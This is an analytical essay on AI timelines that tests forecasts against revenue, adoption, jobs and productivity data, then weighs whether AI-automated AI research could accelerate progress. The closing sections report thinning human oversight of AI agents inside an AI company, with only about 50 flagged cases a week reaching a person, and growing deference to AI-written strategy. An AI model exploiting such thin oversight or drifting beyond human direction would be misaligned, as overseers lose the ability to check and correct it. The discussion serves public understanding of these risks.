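Two people with relatively long timelines made numerical forecasts of revenue, which can be checked against what has happened since. The accusation that sceptics have retreated can't be checked this way, because it concerns their reasoning and implies no prediction about the economy.

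### Erdil's forecast from chip sales

Erdil wanted a trend that forecasters could extend to the full automation of remote work. He chose Nvidia's revenue, because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. He also needed a finishing line, which he took from the wages of people whose work can move online:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
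2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same share worldwide would be about $30 trillion.
3. Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

If Nvidia's revenue kept roughly doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. Erdil thought this unrealistic. He noted that growth had looked linear since early 2023, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to annualised revenue. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion a year would take centuries, which he considered too pessimistic. He preferred a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

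His precedent was the internet industry. Its revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has doubled at most twice more since then after inflation. (His own upper limit of $10 trillion for today's revenue would allow nearly three doublings, but the slowdown is dramatic either way.)

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Each path in the table starts from the $57.0 billion. The slowing path begins with revenue doubling every year, an assumption that may not match Erdil's curve exactly. The last column restarts from the latest quarter's $115.8 billion.

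| Path | Predicted revenue for the latest quarter | Further years to reach $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $77 billion | about 240 |
| Slowing | $103 billion | about 17 |
| Constant growth | $114 billion | about 5½ |
| **Actual** | **$115.8 billion** | |

Revenue has clearly outpaced the linear path. The latest quarter added $78 billion to annualised revenue, about four times the increase Erdil saw in early 2025. Revenue is also ahead of the slowing path and slightly ahead of constant growth, which he gave a probability of about 30%.

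This contradicts the expectation that growth would soon slow, but it leaves the long-run forecast fairly open. If growth starts to slow now, revenue would still not reach $20 trillion until about 2043. If it had started to slow a year earlier, the same formula would have given about 2051. One more year of doubling therefore brings the date forward by about eight years, and a forecaster who relies on this method should revise by a similar amount each year that growth doesn't slow. Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years, and Nvidia's revenue has now doubled in one of those years.

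Chip sales measure investment, which depends on what buyers expect. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales came from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. They buy chips to serve several years of demand that may not arrive. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is eleven years' revenue at its latest run rate. If buyers lost confidence, Nvidia's sales could collapse without any change in what AI can do.

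The $20 trillion revenue threshold assumes that AI will cost about as much as the workers it replaces. If AI turned out to be ten times cheaper, it could do all remote work long before revenue reached $20 trillion. Reaching the threshold would therefore be strong evidence of transformation, but falling short would be much weaker evidence against it.

### Patel's gap between revenue and wages

Customer revenue comes closer to measuring usefulness. In the December 2025 essay that Grilo reposted, Patel wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too small.

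The gap was already much smaller when Patel wrote. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person for OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and says it was almost three times the figure a year earlier. That implies about $3.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Anthropic's filed figures imply about $1.4 billion for the same months. Together the two companies were earning about $20 billion a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would require wages of $200 trillion, well above world output. Patel was probably using the phrase loosely, but if he meant the leading laboratories together, he overstated the gap by a factor of about ten.

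Recomputing the gap for late 2026 means combining figures of different quality. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) gives Anthropic's run rate as $81 billion at the end of October, a figure from the company's own filing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, cites anonymous sources who put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

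| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI (unnamed sources) | Total per year | How many times smaller than $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, times four | about $6 billion | about $14 billion | about $20 billion | about 1,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | $40 billion | $108 billion | about 185 |
| Latest run rates | $81 billion | $50 billion | $131 billion | about 150 |

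The wage figure comes from Erdil. If knowledge workers earned $50 trillion, every gap would be 2.5 times as large, and the latest gap would still be below 400.

The two companies' combined revenue is only approximate because they calculate revenue differently. OpenAI's measure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so a busy month can raise it quickly. Reports also conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed people, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, but later reports give $50 billion for that month. Using $70 billion would narrow the latest gap only from about 150 to about 130, so the uncertainty hardly matters for this test.

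Patel expected models to "start earning 100s of billions" by 2030. Two companies have passed $100 billion with more than three years to go, and growth of about 50% would take them to $200 billion. He was right that revenue would grow but was probably too cautious about how fast. This is a problem for his argument that low revenue showed models lacked important abilities. By the same reasoning, a roughly sevenfold fall in the gap within about a year should count as evidence that they have gained some.

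Erdil's point that revenue per chip had stayed flat has probably weakened too. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, the two companies' revenue grew more than fivefold, about twice as fast as the computing power of the chips sold. So revenue per chip has probably risen, unless these companies now use a much larger share of the world's chips. The rise may not last, since Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing capacity fell in the third quarter, according to The Business Times.

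### Why fast growth need not mean general ability

Sceptics reasonably argue that these figures don't prove timelines are short, because a product can sell extremely well without being able to do most jobs, as spreadsheets and smartphones did. The growth rate doesn't prove it either, because growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was almost twelve times its revenue in 2024, according to Mint. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring its annual revenue to about $92 trillion in 2029, not far below current annual world output. Growth has to slow at some point, but the revenue figures don't show when or why it will.

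The trend has nevertheless lasted longer than a cautious analyst would have guessed. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and another $20 billion or so in the last three would again make the year's total almost twelve times the previous year's. But growth slowed during the year. Revenue rose by about 145% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

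Knowing which occupations the revenue comes from would help distinguish a popular tool from a general worker. Claude Code has driven much of Anthropic's growth. As a rough guess, the world has 30 million programmers who cost an average of $50,000 a year each. Employers would then spend $1.5 trillion a year on programming, and the two companies' $131 billion in revenue is less than a tenth of that. All of it could in principle come from programming. That would be hard to maintain if revenue reached $1 trillion, and impossible at several trillion.

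Anthropic's customer figures are impressive but are weak evidence of broad adoption. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and over 30% of the Global 2000 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. The number of customers paying that much rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months. But $100,000 is less than many large companies spend on one programmer, so a firm can spend that much without changing how it works.

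Revenue can also overstate usefulness if companies sell below cost. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion, so its customers are paying roughly what the business costs to run. Its net loss over nine months was $104 billion, but much of that reflects changes in the value of securities that convert into shares. OpenAI loses far more money on less revenue, so its figures are weaker evidence of what AI is worth to buyers.

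The slowdown at OpenAI bears on the dispute over whether missing abilities or slow adoption limits AI's economic impact. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat for two months, largely because its successor, GPT-6.2, was disappointing, according to people cited by Hindustan Times. If revenue responds to model quality within weeks, firms evidently do not need years of reorganisation before they spend more. However, some of the new customers may have switched from a rival, which would raise OpenAI's sales without changing how much work AI does.

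### How many firms use AI, and how much

The best regular figures on US adoption come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks. It asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks.

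In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The older and newer figures are not comparable, and anyone who joins them into one line will see a sudden jump that did not happen. Even within a series, short movements can mislead. A widely shared chart from September 2025 seemed to show that large companies were using AI less. A year later, use was rising among firms of every size, as this table of six-survey averages from Willison shows for the larger ones:

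| Employees | Share using AI, October 2026 release |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |

Among all US firms, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, according to Census data reproduced in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. That is about eight percentage points a year. At this rate, four-fifths of US firms would be using AI by about 2033, and adoption often speeds up partway through. On this measure, adoption looks likely to take years, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of decades.

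The same page shows health care ahead of the average, with a rise from 18.1% to 27.6%, although Kapoor and Narayanan would expect caution there. They could fairly answer that the question covers any business function, so a clinic that drafts its appointment letters with a chatbot counts as a user even if no doctor would use the chatbot for diagnosis.

Surveys support the sceptics much more on how deeply firms use AI than on how many firms use it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI, far above the Census figure. The Census gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with 3,000 and asks only about the past two weeks, which may explain much of the difference. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves,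 but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Nine in ten of these executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This may be because they use AI so little themselves. Even if it doubled what an executive achieved in those 1.5 hours a week, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%, which is easy to miss.

Small businesses show a similar pattern. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended the bank's training programme. Use of AI among them rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners chose to attend a business course and probably adopt new tools earlier than most, so the 86% is a poor estimate for small firms in general. The 15%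 is stronger evidence that integration lags behind use, because even these keen adopters have mostly not reorganised around AI. They are putting it to more serious use, though, and the share of AI users who apply it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years.

McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect from AI on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Both the adoption view and the missing-abilities view predict growing use without more firms profiting, so the result does little to show which is right. But it counts against the expectation that capable agents would quickly pay for themselves across business.

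### Jobs

Most employers report no change in staff. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, puts reported job cuts at 2% and says two-thirds of adopters mainly used AI to help workers with their tasks. The summary is a weak source on its own, but its numbers fit the other surveys.

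Young workers are the main exception. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is compatible with a large decline in a small group. If, hypothetically, these young workers made up 2% of the workforce, losing 19% of their jobs would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, which would be hard to see in national statistics.

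It is hard to know how much of the gap AI caused. Exposed jobs include programming, where employers had other reasons to hire fewer beginners after the boom of the early 2020s. But the age pattern fits one version of the missing-abilities view. A new graduate offers mostly general knowledge, which models have plenty of. An experienced colleague also knows the firm's customers, its old software and its unwritten rules, and a model that does not learn on the job will not acquire this knowledge. If that explanation is right, the losses should stay concentrated among beginners until models improve at learning. Losses among experienced workers in the same occupations before then would be evidence against Patel's account.

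Surveys of employers could miss this kind of change, because a manager who doesn't replace a junior employee who leaves may not think of it as a job cut caused by AI.

### Software as the sharpest test

Slow adoption should matter least in software, where programmers can try a tool freely and check its output. If slow adoption fully explained AI's small economic effects, software should still show large gains in finished products.

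Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for such gains in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised releases, the versions of a program that developers publish, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so most of the extra activity did not reach users.

Bottlenecks within the work could explain the first drop. Suppose that writing code takes a share c of the effort behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest stays the same. The time per release falls to (1 − c) + c/2.8 of what it was. For releases to rise by 30%, this has to equal 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so c is about 36%. It is plausible that programmers spend a little over a third of their effort writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing changes and finding faults. If so, the agents may be as good at coding as they seem, with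 these other tasks limiting how much releases increase.

But coding activity can rise without bringing a release any closer. An agent may make five small changes where a person would have made one, or write code that somebody later has to repair. The 180% figure is also the top of the range, and the calculation would give coding a larger share if the true increase were smaller.

The missing downloads need a different explanation. Users have limited time and may not want another app, however cheaply a developer can make one. In that case, more software brings little benefit even if AI makes it perfectly. The new releases may also be mostly minor or poor.

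These results suggest that slow adoption is not the whole explanation. Developers were using the tools heavily, yet the number of finished products increased far less than the amount of code. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that individual programmers have adopted AI while their organisations have not, since a company may still review, test and plan software as it did before. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because the delay would then come from redesigning work after programmers adopt AI. A better agent could shorten that delay by doing the reviewing and testing itself.

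The missing-abilities view does better here, though not perfectly. It predicts a large increase in code and a small one in products, because agents can write programs but cannot yet take responsibility for a whole project. It explains revenue less well. Firms are paying Anthropic at a rate of $81 billion a year, and programming is the main source of its growth. These firms may be saving time on internal software, which a count of public releases would miss. They may also be paying for gains they hope to see later. Revenue reflects what buyers expect from a tool, so it can stay high for a year or two while they find out whether they were right.

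### The productivity J-curve

Economists have a standard reason to expect gains to appear late. A major technology requires investment in retraining and new procedures, which official statistics mostly do not count as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stagnates at first, then rises when the new procedures begin to produce goods that the statistics do count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. The usual historical example is the electrification of factories.

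An imaginary firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, the equivalent of five full-time employees reorganise the firm around AI instead of producing goods. Annual output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%, even though everyone is working as hard as before. In the third year, the new arrangements start to work and output rises to $11 million. Someone who looked only at the first two years would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive.

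The J-curve is a serious objection to reading much into the flat figures of 2026, because even a technology that was going to transform the economy could produce such figures at first. Capable programming agents had existed for less than a year when the evidence on releases came out, and most firms had barely begun to use agents in other work.

Some of the evidence, however, fits the J-curve badly. If the J-curve is right, firms should now be investing heavily in reorganisation, but the surveys mostly show shallower changes. Executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week are not obviously rebuilding their companies around it. Nine in ten report no effect on productivity, whereas firms at the bottom of a J-curve should often report a loss. Productivity seems flat largely because firms use AI so little. If so, most firms have yet to enter the period of heavy investment, which would delay the gains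 further, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

The J-curve also doesn't predict how large the later gains will be. A firm can spend years reorganising around a technology that improves its output by 2%. The curve doesn't distinguish well between the sceptical views either. If a model lacks an important ability, firms might stay at the bottom of the curve, and for the first few years nobody could tell this apart from an ordinary delay.

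The J-curve's predicted rise in productivity can be tested once someone gives it a size and a date, as the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues in effect did. Over the following three years, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecast amounts to nearly half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, several times Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's. We should know by early 2029 whether they were right. If productivity at their firms has risen by 10% instead of 1.4%, long timelines will be much harder to defend on economic grounds. The J-curve will be a much less convincing explanation for missing gains if even heavy users still report none by then.

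## Whether AI research done by AI can have large effects before wide adoption

If AI took over AI research, an AI company could make several years of progress in a few months while hospitals, banks and law firms carried on as before. Only the company itself would need to adopt the technology, and surveys of firms would miss the change. The argument from slow adoption could therefore be right about hospitals and banks but still be a poor guide to when AI first has very large effects.

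AI research done by AI could have large effects before wide adoption through software-only acceleration, a rapid speed-up of AI progress without matching growth in computing hardware. Many forecasts of transformative AI within a few years depend on this acceleration.

### The last job and the first large effect

In her 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Cotra said they were "asking very different questions", because he was thinking about when AI replaces the last job and she was thinking about where it first has explosive consequences. If AI took between two and fifty years to transform each of a hundred industries, the average might be thirty years, but the first large effect would come after two.

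Cotra was especially worried about harmful uses, because regulation and customers' preferences don't hold them back the way they hold back helpful ones. In the scenario she feared, AI companies concentrate on research and sell just enough to keep going. They don't perfect products such as personal assistants, because that will be much easier once the research has succeeded. She thought the rest of the world could feel the effects suddenly within a few years, too soon for governments to respond well.

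Narayanan agreed that the companies were aiming for a very general system, and said some executives had stated this openly. But he thought they had already been forced to put much more effort into products than they had hoped. Their revenue since then supports his view, because companies that neglected their products would not be selling over $100 billion worth of AI a year.

However, a company can sell AI products and still withhold some abilities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research. Outsiders can therefore use a very capable product without seeing the ability that matters most to Cotra's scenario.

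### Erdil's objections and his 10% estimate

In his April 2025 essay, Erdil gave three reasons to doubt software-only acceleration:

- **Research jobs are as messy as other jobs.** Writing code and reasoning about results is only part of the work, so AI research should not be much easier to automate than remote work in general.
- **Experiments need computing power and data.** A company that gained a million automated researchers but no chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.
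- **Efficiency gains may appear only at scale.** Many important software improvements seem to work only in very large training runs, so software progress may slow down if the supply of chips stops growing.

He gave a 10% chance that, within the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong" and thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if they failed. These figures imply only about a 20% chance that the arguments fail, which is low for arguments he considered weak.

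His definition also leaves out some large accelerations. Progress at three times the normal rate for two years would not count, even though it would amount to six years' worth, compared with two and a half years' worth from three months at ten times the normal rate.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect evidence on the objections about computing power and scale. One study they cite found that pretraining became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale, as Erdil would expect. Another estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This estimate shows how heavily researchers rely on experiments, but not how many fewer they would need if AI chose them better. A study that tried to measure how far extra researchers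 can make up for having fewer chips was inconclusive.

Wiblin also mentions a researcher who said that some tasks that each took a year during a doctorate ten years ago would now take an afternoon. Much of the speedup came from shared code. Yet the field as a whole advanced at a roughly constant pace, presumably because the remaining problems became harder.

Erdil expects AI progress to accelerate once AI has automated much of the economy, because faster economic growth would then pay for the chips and data that AI research needs. This acceleration would come too late to make full automation happen much sooner.

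### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and his co-authors, mostly economists, reduce much of this dispute to one number. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The number is the product of the strengths of these three links. If it is greater than one, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

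They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. The return to research is the ratio of the two growth rates, ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.
2. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to a strength of 6.5 for the link from algorithms to capability.
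3. For the product to exceed one, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The total strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which is too low for the effect to sustain itself.

With a strength of 0.6, an improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Progress is much faster than without the feedback, but it slows down if companies stop adding researchers and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. In its model, AI development can pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without passing it. The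 speed of progress alone is therefore poor evidence of whether AI development has passed the threshold.

The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. This table repeats it with other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, keeping everything else the same:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
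| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9% would already be enough. Other corrections point the opposite way, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them and research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the return to research and raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger and acceleration could become self-sustaining in the near future.

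Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one free would halve the total cost, but further progress would then depend on the other.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising algorithms, mathematics and programming, but more slowly at most economically valuable work. That would partly support long timelines, because very fast AI research would not produce a system that could do most jobs. However, AI could still improve rapidly at some harmful tasks, such as hacking, because a computer can also check whether an attempt to break into another computer has worked.

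Sales also matter to the feedback, because revenue pays for chips. A company that neglected its products, as in Cotra's scenario, would have to keep persuading investors to fund its chip purchases.

### Narayanan's argument in 2026

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said he took recursive self-improvement seriously but was not very worried about it. He distinguished it from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies any of the others.

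He pointed out that a company claiming an AI had built its successor could mean very different things. A language model might suggest many small changes, test them automatically and keep the ones that worked, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other extreme, AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI systems. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mostly with qualities that a computer can measure, such as speed and efficiency. Creativity is much harder to improve this way because nobody has a clear test for it.

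Narayanan repeated that the barriers to economic transformation lie outside the laboratory. He gave similar reasons for doubting that superintelligence would follow automatically. New medical treatments often need trials of thousands of people that take 10 to 15 years. Predicting the weather on a particular day a year ahead is practically impossible, however intelligent the forecaster.

These examples are good evidence against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work. They don't answer Cotra's question about the first large effect, because someone could use AI to attack computer networks without waiting for anything like a clinical trial. Narayanan also argued that AI systems that own and run companies would be dystopian even if they were well behaved, and that governments should prevent this. Preventing it may be good policy, but his argument is not evidence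 about what companies will do.

He also conceded a limit to the "normal technology" framework, which he called correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The history of electricity can't show how likely such a discontinuity is. His doubts about a discontinuity rest largely on AI's weakness at tasks that are hard to check, and he described his explanations of that weakness as hypotheses that still need testing.

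### What AI companies report about themselves

Public benchmarks can show that a model is capable, but not how much it speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that measuring this speedup requires evidence from inside AI companies. That is reasonable, but it means much of the evidence comes from companies with products to sell.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

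Even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest. But according to The Decoder, human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change, unless the ratings became much more generous in that time.

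Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a May 2026 lecture, published as *Import AI 458*, that some colleagues no longer wrote any code and instead managed and checked Claude's work. In one experiment, a single person set the initial directions for nine research agents. Clark said Anthropic felt more like a company of 40,000 people than one of 4,000. He predicted that AI would design its own successors without human help by December 2028, and he challenged his audience to tell him "how the world stays normal".

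If Anthropic had the research capacity of ten times as many people, its models should be improving much faster. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Wiblin notes that Claude Mythos Preview made six months of progress in about three on the company's version of the capabilities index, but that progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. He thinks the jump came mainly from training a much larger model. Two releases are not enough to settle the matter, but they fit Erdil's claim that computing power limits research.

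Wiblin also examined Anthropic's report that Mythos suggested a better research direction than its staff 64% of the time. Anthropic had chosen cases in which researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn. In cases where they thought they had chosen well, the model's suggestion was better only 20% of the time. AI judges made these comparisons too. The results suggest that Mythos could be useful for second opinions, but they are weak evidence that it should set the direction.

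Outsiders can check little of what AI companies report. For example, Kirgis and his co-authors point out that OpenAI credited its GPT-5.6 Sol model with helping to train a smaller model and saving researchers several weeks. OpenAI did not mention this in the 81-page document it published about its models' abilities and safety.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues provide independent evidence from what they call "shadow evaluations". They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

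They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck at this stage. The agents also began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had first tried.

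The two agents made mistakes once those hypotheses ran into problems. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on results from small or artificial datasets. The team's reviewing agent never recommended accepting a draft, and the two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

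This is good evidence that these models could not yet replace a researcher on an open-ended project, but it concerns only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the authors, who acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting imminent runaway self-improvement. The researchers released the reviews and many of the records so that others could check their interpretation.

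AI companies also may not need agents that can write an original conference paper. An agent that does all the engineering lets one researcher pursue several ideas at once, and much progress in AI may come from improving things that a computer can measure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against AI fully automating AI research than against AI speeding it up.

### Whether Narayanan's condition is met

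Narayanan told Cotra in 2025 that his views would "substantially change" if AI companies were rapidly giving their systems deference in very broad areas, including team leadership, purchasing decisions and control of significant sums of money. The evidence so far matches parts of that description:

| What Cotra described | Evidence by September 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly takes on more responsibility | Anthropic's "leads" share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | Yes, by the company's own account |
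| People defer to it in very broad areas | Staff delegate much of the coding and analysis, but still check and direct it | Partly |
| It reaches team-leader level | People supervise the work that Claude "leads", and the agents in the shadow evaluations showed poor judgement | No |
| It handles purchasing and large sums of money | No public evidence from inside AI companies | Not shown |

The condition is partly met, because AI companies now trust AI to do a great deal of work but mostly not to decide which work is worth doing. The strongest evidence of change comes from the companies themselves, while researchers who already doubted that the change would go far have provided the clearest evidence that AI's judgement is poor.

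People can also end up checking little of the work AI does. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action, and other software flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, but only about 50 cases a week reached a person. Clark says that Claude also writes many of the documents staff use to think through strategy, although people are looking for ways to mark how much of each document they endorse. If people began endorsing these documents out of routine, they would be deferring to Claude even though they remained formally in charge.

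The best public examples of AI making purchases come from outside AI companies, and they are not encouraging. Wiblin describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though many cafés with human managers fail too.

Narayanan gave his keynote two months before Anthropic published its index. In 2025 he had supported disclosures of this kind because they would let people see a change coming. But yearly disclosures would be too slow when the share of work led by AI can rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

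Inside an AI company, control over computing power may matter more than control over money. If Claude decided which experiments ran and how many chips each got, and researchers usually accepted its decisions, Narayanan's condition would nearly be met even if Claude never bought anything.
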